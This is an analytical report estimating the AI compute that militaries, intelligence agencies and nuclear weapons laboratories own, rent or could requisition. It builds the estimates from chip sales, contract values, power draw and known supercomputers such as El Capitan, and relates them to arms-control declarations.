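# How much AI compute militaries and intelligence agencies control

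## What counts as AI compute under military control

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to search intercepted messages, help choose targets and do office work. Nuclear weapons laboratories run it alongside their simulations. These uses require data centers full of specialized chips, and no government publishes how many of those chips its security services control. Any estimate has to draw on budgets, contracts, chip sales and the few machines that agencies describe publicly. The number matters to defense planners, and it also matters for arms control because proposals for monitoring advanced AI often depend on knowing where the largest computers are. A rule that exempted military sites would leave their chips uncounted.

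The publicly known military supercomputers are small compared with commercial ones. In March 2025, the largest known public-sector AI supercomputer was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest known company-owned machine, which had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. That makes El Capitan equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026, so El Capitan accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total.

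A looser definition of "control" raises the total by a factor of hundreds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American companies, subject to American law. Counting whatever the US government could requisition in an emergency gives more than 10 million H100s, while the total that agencies own is far closer to El Capitan's 44,000.

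### Chips, clouds and declarations

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processor (TPU). AI compute is the combined capacity of such chips. Newer chips do several times the work of older ones, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of compute. Analysts therefore convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. On Epoch AI's scale, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. The survey compared El Capitan with Colossus in 16-bit operations, so the figure of 44,000 H100e is approximate. The unit measures what a chip could do at full speed, so a weapons laboratory's computer counts at its full capacity even if it mostly runs simulations of explosions.

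Five companies, known as hyperscalers, hold most of the world's AI compute. Four of them rent capacity to outsiders through their clouds. The fifth, Meta, had no cloud division at the time of Epoch AI's count.

A classified cloud is a group of data centers that a commercial provider runs for secret government work, on networks separate from the internet. Amazon says the first was the Top Secret "region" that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened in 2014. A region is a group of data centers that customers rent as one location. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that classified data centers are physically separate from those that serve unclassified networks and follow stricter security rules. It also reports that US agencies run their classified AI models mainly on AWS.

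A declaration is a report to a registry or treaty body that gives a computing cluster's location, size and operator. A military exemption is a clause that frees defense or national-security facilities from making one. Checks on declarations mostly concern buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspections and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips in a data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the search for undeclared clusters using satellite images, suppliers' records and reviews of building designs for hidden rooms, a practice that nuclear inspectors already follow. For a treaty, who controls physical access to a data center therefore matters more than who uses its computers.

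### Owned, dedicated, shared and claimable

Owned compute consists of chips that belong to a military, an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons agency. El Capitan is the plainest example.

Dedicated compute belongs to a company that reserves it for defense or intelligence customers. Classified cloud is the main known form. The agencies may use every chip in a data center, but the company keeps them when the contract ends.

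Shared compute is commercial capacity that defense customers use for some of their work alongside other customers. For example, the unclassified networks of US intelligence agencies run in the same commercial data centers that the general public uses. Nobody can identify specific chips in these data centers as military, because the same server may run military and civilian jobs within hours of each other. The only sensible measure of shared compute is therefore average use. If a military service keeps 500 chips busy around the clock, the right entry is 500, regardless of how many chips the data center holds.

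Claimable compute is commercial capacity that a government could direct to defense use by law or order. The clearest American precedent is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let presidents put defense orders ahead of civilian ones. This tier is by far the largest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The 72 percent is close to the hyperscalers' 71 percent only by coincidence, since the first figure counts chips by location and the second by owner.

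Claimable compute should be counted separately from military compute because a government cannot always put it to military or intelligence use quickly. In the spring of 2026, the United States had most of the world's AI chips on its soil, but the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) still struggled to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, and the agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable buildings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies could not quickly convert commercial data centers to classified work either.

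That May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress about the shortage. Lehane (2026) asked for compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government stores in case supply is cut off. The letter is lobbying, since OpenAI sells the models that would run on such a reserve, but its complaint about delay matches what current and former officials told reporters. Legal power over chips helps little in the first week of a crisis if the chips are in unsuitable buildings. It might help a lot over a year, and a government willing to train a model at an ordinary commercial site under guard could act sooner.

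### Three tests for placing a machine

Three questions place most machines: who decides what runs on the chips, who can shut other users out, and who could admit an inspector.

Controlling compute means deciding what runs on the hardware, which is separate from setting the terms of use for a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labeled the company a supply chain risk (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*). Anthropic could withhold its model but had no say over the chips, and by May the Pentagon had signed other companies that accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks.

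A commercial customer can also be responsible for all the work on a chip without controlling it. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer may lack operational control of the underlying chips and be unable to switch them to its own research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* has to allow for this.

Compute is dedicated rather than shared when the customer can keep others from using it. A military customer that reserves capacity the provider cannot resell has something close to its own machine. With a pay-as-you-go account, it gets no priority over other customers when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, when Anthropic at times had to ration its chatbot at peak hours.

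For a treaty, the most relevant test of control is who can admit an inspector. A hyperscaler can admit one to an ordinary data center. It also owns the building that houses a classified cloud, but it needs the government's consent to let anyone in, and the government is very unlikely to give that consent for a foreign inspector without a clearance. Company ownership is therefore not enough to let a registry cover a classified cloud.

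| Tier | Who decides what runs | Who can shut others out | Who could admit an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Dedicated | Cleared customers, each for its own work | The company, under government security rules | The company, with the government's consent |
| Shared | Each customer, for the capacity it rents | The company | The company |
| Claimable | The company and its customers, until an order comes | The company, until an order comes | The company, until an order comes |

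When the answers conflict, compute counts as owned if a military or intelligence agency holds legal title to it. Any other compute counts as dedicated if the agency can exclude other users, and as shared if it can't.

### Sorting the borderline cases

El Capitan belongs in the owned tier of military compute, even though the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads, is part of the Department of Energy and private contractors operate its laboratories. The government holds title to the machine, the weapons program sets its work, and the agency controls access. Such machines have also run AI models. Lehane told Congress that researchers at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, ran OpenAI's o3 model on their Venado supercomputer for national security research.

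Public datasets do not label any of this compute as military. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has a "public" category that groups weapons laboratories with universities and civilian science centers, and Epoch AI puts the national laboratories in a group called "Other", so anyone counting military compute has to classify the machines one by one. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 accelerators in 2019 and belonged to the same department as El Capitan, but it would not have counted as owned military compute because it served a civilian science laboratory.

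A defense contractor's own cluster is harder to categorize. Contractors on classified programs have generally had to build and maintain computers on their own premises, according to Amazon, which advertises an alternative. The contractor owns the cluster and runs the jobs, but the jobs come from a defense program, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees how the contractor handles secrets. A cluster kept for classified programs is dedicated compute, while one that the same company uses to design airliners is only claimable.

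Such clusters may be small, and a registry might well exempt those below a certain size, but they could still be dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers excluding data centers too small for large training runs, but warns that progress in distributed training, which splits one job among several sites, may make small clusters useful in combination.

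Amazon's advertised alternative is AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened in mid-2026 and lets contractors run classified work in AWS's Secret-East region. Northrop Grumman was the first to do so, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). AWS owns and manages the machines, while the contractor owns the workload and pays for what it uses. The Defense Information Systems Agency authorizes the service to hold Secret information. Contractors can set up a new environment in days, whereas buying hardware used to take months.

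For Northrop Grumman, the AWS Secret Cloud region is shared compute, because the company rents by use and cannot evict other tenants. For a treaty, the region should count as dedicated, because a declaration covers a whole facility rather than a customer account, and nobody without a clearance can rent there or visit. All of its accelerators therefore belong in the dedicated tier, regardless of who is renting them. This classification slightly overstates defense use, because AWS also offers its Secret Cloud to federal civilian agencies.

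Weapons agencies also rent compute. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with AWS, for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design secrets. One agency can thus appear in the owned tier for its supercomputers and in the dedicated tier for its cloud, and the two entries should stay separate.

Chatbots for soldiers, such as those on GenAI.mil, the portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025, may run on chips that are not dedicated to the military. If a chatbot runs on a government cloud such as AWS GovCloud, which has served many federal agencies since 2011, the Pentagon picks the model and sets the rules for its staff, but the provider can run a civilian agency's work on the same hardware. This is shared compute, and the entry is the average number of chips that soldiers keep busy. If the Pentagon moved the same software to a Secret cloud region,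 the chips behind it would become dedicated, though soldiers might notice no difference.

Compute at Chinese universities with military ties falls into several tiers. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the People's Liberation Army, so accelerators in its own facilities count as owned. It also built Tianhe-2, a 2013 supercomputer with 48,000 accelerators, for a civilian national computing center in Guangzhou, but building the machine did not give the university control of it. Beihang University in Beijing does much defense research but answers to a civilian ministry. Its general campus cluster is claimable at most, while a cluster it reserved for a military project would count as dedicated, just as a company's would. Chip-sales data are too coarse to distinguish these tiers. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, and its "China" category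 covers every mainland buyer and does not imply state ownership.

### Counting a chip twice, and counting chips that do not exist

The most common mistake with classified cloud compute is to count it twice, once for the provider and once for the military. Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company and Amazon's self-designed chips to Amazon. Amazon's share of the world total therefore already includes the accelerators in AWS's classified regions.

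As a hypothetical example, suppose the world has 15 million H100e and Amazon has 2 million of them, including 100,000 in classified regions. A correct table moves the 100,000 from Amazon's commercial line to a dedicated military line, leaving 1.9 million on the commercial line and the world total unchanged. The faulty table keeps Amazon at 2 million and adds 100,000 for the military, which overstates the world total by less than 1 percent, a negligible error.

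Double counting matters when someone uses the table to judge a registry. Under a military exemption, Amazon would declare 1.9 million chips, and an analyst who had recorded 2 million as declared would overstate the registry's coverage by the 100,000 exempt chips. Servers in Secret Cloud for Industry could be counted three times, by Amazon, Northrop Grumman and the Pentagon office that pays Northrop Grumman. Recording one owner and one tier for each chip, with users listed in a separate column, avoids these errors.

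Contract values are far more misleading. Denford and colleagues collected 1,743 federal contracts, dated September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent. The government had obligated, or committed itself to pay, $7.2 billion. Spending would reach the potential value only if agencies took up every option and placed every order that the contracts allow. An estimate of chips based on potential value would therefore start from a figure almost thirteen times the amount obligated.

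Even the $7.2 billion is mostly for services, not hardware. Two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information services, cover 98 percent of the spending, and Denford and colleagues could not determine how much of the government's money goes to data centers. Their search would also miss cloud contracts whose descriptions don't mention AI, so military chip spending could exceed their total. Cloud contracts are hard to count as AI compute because they pay for storage and ordinary processors as well as accelerators. In 2013, years before today's chatbots existed, the CIA signed a $600 million deal with AWS for general cloud services for all the intelligence agencies.

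Announcements should also be treated with caution. Amazon has promised "up to" $50 billion to expand its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, with a goal of 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity, but this expansion is only planned, and the GovCloud part would also serve civilian agencies. As of May 2026, the White House had approved the request for $9 billion for spy agencies' chips but Congress had not, and only part of the money would go to sites for Grace Blackwell chips. The administration was also shifting $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity faster. Washington Technology reported an Amazon "investment" of up to $1 billion in the intelligence agencies, running to October 2030, but it consists of cloud credits, which lower the agencies' bills and may not add any chips.

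## Totaling the world's AI compute and converting money and power into chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2025, and probably about twice that by the end of September 2026. A military's apparent share can therefore halve depending on which date is used for the total. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates. Few companies publish chip counts, but most publish revenue, so Epoch AI estimates chip counts from revenue. Similar arithmetic can convert a defense budget or a site's power supply into H100e.

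### From company accounts to chips

Nvidia sells more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute and discloses more than its rivals do. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for computing hardware, leaving out networking equipment. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the sales mix, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold.

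In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 80 percent came from the H100 and the closely related H200, which sold for roughly $28,200 each, so Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. The full model, which also removes software revenue and adjusts for calendar quarters, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. One Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million. The 8 percent gap is small for an estimate that depends on press reports of prices.

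The other makers' totals are harder to estimate. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and a model of what each chip costs to produce. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Those figures rely on one disclosure, information about some large data centers, and estimates from a few analysts. Most of the database's 90 percent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

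### Converting chips to H100e

Most of the factors below come from dividing H100e by units in Epoch AI's production table. The Blackwell factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 100,000 Blackwells equal 250,000 H100e.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
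| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | $33,000–42,000 | $13,000–17,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | $38,000–49,000 | $15,000–20,000 |
| AMD MI300A | 0.99 | $6,700 | $6,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | $15,000 | $42,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,000 |

The Trainium2 price is what Amazon pays its suppliers, so no outside buyer could get it.

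In one case from the smuggling investigations, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If 80 percent of the missing 50,000 were B200s, which count as 2.5 H100e each, and the rest were H100s, the total is 40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 × 1 = 110,000 H100e, or two and a half times the capacity of El Capitan.

Huawei's chips may do less in practice than their rated speeds suggest.

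### The total and its date

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure of more than 15 million H100e to January 8, 2026, but the figure used Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 16 million at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December. Not all of those chips were running, because chips take time to go from sale to operation. If that takes three months, about 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

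Two growth rates each suggest a total of a little over 40 million H100e in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e of September 2025 would become about 42 million a year later. Epoch AI also found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip makers added some 9 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, so at that rate they would add about 22.5 million in the same quarters of 2026. With the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the total would be about 43 million.

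So 42 million is a reasonable central figure for chips sold by the end of September 2026. Applying the full 1.5-fold error gives a range of 28 to 63 million. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different chips partly cancel out and the Nvidia estimate came close to Huang's count. If installation takes three months, roughly 33 million H100e would have been operating by then.

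The world total is growing so fast that a machine's share of it soon becomes outdated, so a military holding should always be compared with the total for the same date. El Capitan's 44,000 H100e were about 0.2 percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 and about 0.1 percent nine months later. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, enough for 45 El Capitans.

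### Who owns the chips

To divide Nvidia's sales among buyers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It then splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle. Because these buyers get discounts, Epoch assigns them 3 to 6 percent more chips than their revenue share implies. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google.

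The five hyperscalers together had 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter. The table below applies the published shares to a world total of 20 million H100e. "Other" is the remainder, so errors in any other row carry over into it.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share | H100e | Military compute inside the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
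| Five US hyperscalers | 71% | 14.2 million | Classified clouds; most shared compute |
| Chinese buyers, official channels | Just over 5% | About 1.1 million | Chinese military purchases, not separated |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 850,000 | Any capacity defense users rent |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 3% | 550,000 | Any capacity defense users rent |
| Other | About 17% | About 3.4 million | Weapons laboratories' machines; contractors' own clusters |

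CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a newer type of cloud company that mostly rents out AI chips. The "Other" category includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, which may own most of the category's Nvidia chips. It also includes research institutions, businesses that buy their own servers, and Tesla, which had 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Many of the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI" are in this category too. Governments outside the United States promote these projects, but companies mostly own them. Sovereign AI made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so counting it as state property would badly overstate what governments hold.

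### China's share and the smuggled chips

The figure in the Chinese row is too low because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out both chips that entered China in violation of US export controls and American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The central estimates are 530,000 H100e for the first method, 700,000 for the second, and 660,000 for the two combined, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for the combined estimate. That range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction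 of smuggling is detected, so the model uses values from 10 to 80 percent.

Adding 660,000 to the official 1.1 million brings China to about 9 percent of the world total, or between 7 and 14 percent across the range of smuggling estimates. Epoch AI gets a similar share, 10 percent, by a different method that uses customs records and Chinese production since 2022, which makes the higher share more believable than the 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* identifies Malaysia as one likely smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

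Smuggled chips are also already in the world total, since Nvidia recorded them as sales to someone else. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they are counted under "Other". About a fifth of that category may therefore be in China. An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's row should subtract them from "Other".

China's own factories are unlikely to raise its share soon. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute.

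### Where the military chips are

The table of owners includes most military compute. Chips that US agencies buy for themselves fall under "Other", so that category's total can serve as an upper limit on what they might have bought in secret.

El Capitan is visible even in the sales data. It runs on AMD's MI300A, a chip designed mainly for scientific computing, and Epoch AI assigns all MI300A sales to "Other". AMD shipped about 57,000 H100e of MI300As in the first three quarters of 2024, and El Capitan's 44,000 would account for roughly three quarters of that. The order stands out because few other customers wanted the chip. An order for 44,000 H100s would not have stood out among the 2.7 million Hopper chips Nvidia sold that year.

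The database leaves out some military chips. It covers six chip designers, with records starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. It excludes gaming processors and cheaper data center models such as Nvidia's L40, which an agency could use for small jobs. It would also exclude an accelerator that an intelligence agency commissioned for itself. Chips from before 2022 add little to the total because most of the stock was sold in the last two years, but they may make up a larger share of the compute at agencies that replace hardware slowly.

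### How much the leading developers use

A military could own a small share of the world's chips and still have enough to train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
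| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably in operation. Compared with El Capitan, OpenAI had about 40 times the capacity, and even SpaceXAI had 14 times. These fleets also serve customers. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running its products, so a military that wanted only to train models could manage with less.

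The largest single sites are a second point of comparison. In Epoch AI's list, the largest site had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026. The March 2026 site was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. By November 2026, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

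Training a strong model takes fewer chips than the largest AI sites hold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that rate, training Grok 4 would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. El Capitan would need about 11 months to do the same training, with no other work, and by then the model would be well behind the newest ones. A few hundred thousand linked H100e is a reasonable minimum for a frontier-scale cluster in 2026.

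### Public and private supercomputers

A separate Epoch AI dataset lists individual AI supercomputers and labels their owners public or private. The private share of the listed capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Over that period, public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year.

The dataset is a sample that probably over-represents governments, because public laboratories tend to announce their machines. A 20 percent government share of the world's AI compute is implausible, since it would be 4 million H100e, more than the whole "Other" category, which also includes dozens of neoclouds. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief, reports that Epoch AI's cluster data cover only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the data in its analysis and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The dataset is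 useful for finding particular government machines and following the trend, but much less useful for estimating the public share of the world total.

### Converting power to H100e

Secret data centers still need electricity, and power is often the only thing outsiders can learn about a site. How they convert it into a number of chips depends on whether the figure is IT power, which is what the servers and their networking equipment can draw, or site power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses.

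The company CoreWeave is a solid starting point because it disclosed both its chip count and its power capacity. At the end of 2024, it had 250,000 chips, nearly all H100s and H200s, on 360 megawatts of IT power, or about 690,000 H100e per gigawatt. Blackwell chips do more computation per watt. A B200 needs about 2,080 watts of IT power, including its share of the server's power, so a gigawatt could in theory run 480,000 of them, or 1.2 million H100e.

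Actual sites fall short of that theoretical figure. Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, had about 510,000 H100e on 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or 864,000 per gigawatt, possibly because some of its chips had not yet been installed. At that ratio, OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts would hold 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table above. This is only a weak check, since Epoch AI derived the 1.74 million figure from the same power disclosure.

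Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips. For Blackwell chips, that makes site power 15 to 24 percent higher than IT power, so dividing Abilene's factor by 1.2 gives about 720,000 H100e per gigawatt of site power. A reasonable range is 600,000 to 1 million. The low end is close to the ratio at New Carlisle, where about 700,000 H100e of mostly Amazon chips share 1.1 gigawatts. The high end assumes a site filled with B200s.

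On these figures, a 50-megawatt Blackwell site holds about 36,000 H100e, with a range of 30,000 to 50,000, which is roughly the size of El Capitan. The number of H100e per megawatt will rise as chips improve. Google's TPUv7 needs about 1,700 watts of IT power for 2.3 H100e, or 1.35 million H100e per gigawatt.

The Decoder reported that the world's 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 1.5 million per gigawatt. Applying that ratio to a whole site's power would overstate its chips about twofold, because Epoch AI's power totals include only the chips' rated draw.

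### Converting dollars to H100e

The table shows what $100 million buys at commercial prices, assuming Blackwell hardware unless noted.

| What $100 million buys | H100e | Price assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 5,100–7,600 | $33,000–49,000 per chip |
| Complete server racks | 4,500–5,700 | $44,000–55,000 per chip |
| A new data center with its chips | 2,000–2,500 | $40,000–50,000 per H100e |
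| One year's rental, H100 or B200 | 4,400–7,300 | $2.60–3.90 per chip-hour |

An agency that spends $100 million on racks at $46,500 per chip gets 2,150 Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that is about 5,400 H100e, an eighth of El Capitan's total. If the $100 million also has to cover the building and power equipment, it buys fewer than half as many chips.

The data center row has the weakest evidence. New Carlisle, with 700,000 H100e, cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. The lower price comes from a Financial Times report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwells for Abilene. Epoch AI thinks the racks should cost about half that much, so the $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

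The rental prices are Epoch AI's assumptions for 2025, $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a B200, raised by roughly 30 percent to match the increase in prices in 2026. OpenAI's reported spending is consistent with them. It paid about $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged just over 1 million H100e. That is about $15,000 per H100e for the year, so $100 million would rent about 6,700 H100e for a year. Buyers in a hurry can pay much more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. That could be as much as $50,000 per H100e each year.

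The amount of compute a budget buys depends on when it is spent. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,700, so $100 million spent on chips bought about 3,300 H100e, roughly half of what the same money buys in Blackwells. For classified work, all of these figures are closer to maximums, because the agency also has to pay for guarded buildings, separate networks and staff with clearances.

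## Counting the computers that US defense and intelligence agencies own

US defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies probably own AI compute equal to about 67,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and the El Capitan supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of that. Machines with known chip counts add up to about 53,000 H100e. Nearly all of that is at three nuclear weapons laboratories, while the Pentagon's research supercomputers have fewer than 400 H100e.

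| Machine | Operator | AI chips | Date | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,544 MI300A | Nov. 2024 | 44,100 |
| Tuolumne | Lawrence Livermore | 4,608 MI300A | Nov. 2024 | 4,600 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 GH200 | 2024 or 2025 | 2,600 |
| El Dorado | Sandia | About 1,500 MI300A | 2024 | 1,500 |
| Blueback | Navy | 128 MI300A, 24 L40 | Due 2024 | 130 |
| Two unnamed systems | Air Force | 64 H100 NVL, 30 L40S | Due 2026 | 65 |
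| Raider | Air Force | 132 A100, 30 A40 | By Oct. 2024 | 47 |
| Nautilus | Navy | 128 A100, 16 A40 | Apr. 2023 | 43 |
| SCOUT | Army | 136 V100, 512 T4 | By Oct. 2024 | 42 |
| Coral (testbed) | Pentagon | About 64 A100 | By Nov. 2026 | 20 |
| Narwhal | Navy | 112 V100 | By Oct. 2024 | 7 |
| Warhawk | Air Force | 104 V100 | By Oct. 2024 | 6 |
| Carpenter | Army | 8 A40 | By Oct. 2024 | 1 |

The earlier conversion table omits several of these chips because they are too old or too minor. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has no fast 8-bit mode. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed for such chips, which makes a V100 worth about 0.06 H100e. The T4 is worth about 0.07 H100e, the A40 0.15, the L40 0.18, the L40S 0.37, and the H100 NVL, a slower version of the H100, about 0.84.

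### The Pentagon's research supercomputers

The Pentagon buys supercomputers for its scientists and engineers through the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP), run by an Army research center in Vicksburg, Mississippi. Its users forecast ocean conditions, design ships and aircraft, and simulate weapons tests. They mostly need ordinary processors, so the program mostly buys those.

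DoD HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems* lists the hardware in each type of node, or server, so multiplying the GPUs per node by the number of nodes gives the total. Raider, an Air Force machine, has about 1,600 nodes, but only 32 are machine-learning nodes. Each of those has four A100s, for a total of 128 A100s, or 41 H100e. A few more GPUs for graphics and logins bring Raider's total to 47 H100e.

Newer purchases follow the same pattern. DoD HPCMP's *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center* describes two Air Force systems, bought with fiscal 2025 money, that have a combined 165,760 processor cores and 64 H100s. In fiscal 2023, the program ran two machines mainly for AI, SCOUT and Onyx-MLA, which is no longer listed. Together they offered users about 7 million GPU-hours that year. Their GPUs were old, so xAI's Colossus, with its original 100,000 H100s, could have done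 the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic in under five hours.

Some machines are missing from the table because their GPU counts aren't public. Two of these are Army systems that DoD HPCMP bought with fiscal 2022 money, which had more than 3 petaflops (3 quadrillion operations a second) meant for AI. If that came from A100s, it would have taken 150 to 310 of them, or 50 to 100 H100 equivalents.

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened another, Flyer, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio on June 18, 2026 (Law, *Flyer Supercomputer Ribbon Cutting*, 2026). A blog post, *8.7 Petaflops Bring Hypersonics, AI, and Next-Generation Aircraft Design* (2026), puts its cost at $20 million and its speed at 8.7 petaflops. That much money would have bought 800 H100s, but it also had to pay for 186,000 processor cores and 18 petabytes of storage. Raider has a similar speed and core count with 162 GPUs,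 so Flyer probably has a few hundred at most.

The program also has restricted-access systems that it doesn't describe, but its total speed limits how large they could be. After the fiscal 2022 purchase, the total was 118 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, and later announcements give only a minimum of 100. If all 118 petaflops came from MI300As, the chip in El Capitan, the program would own about 1,900 of them. The limit is loose, because chips like the T4 and L40S do useful AI work but add almost nothing to a 64-bit total. Still, a hidden cluster of tens of thousands of H100s would exceed it.

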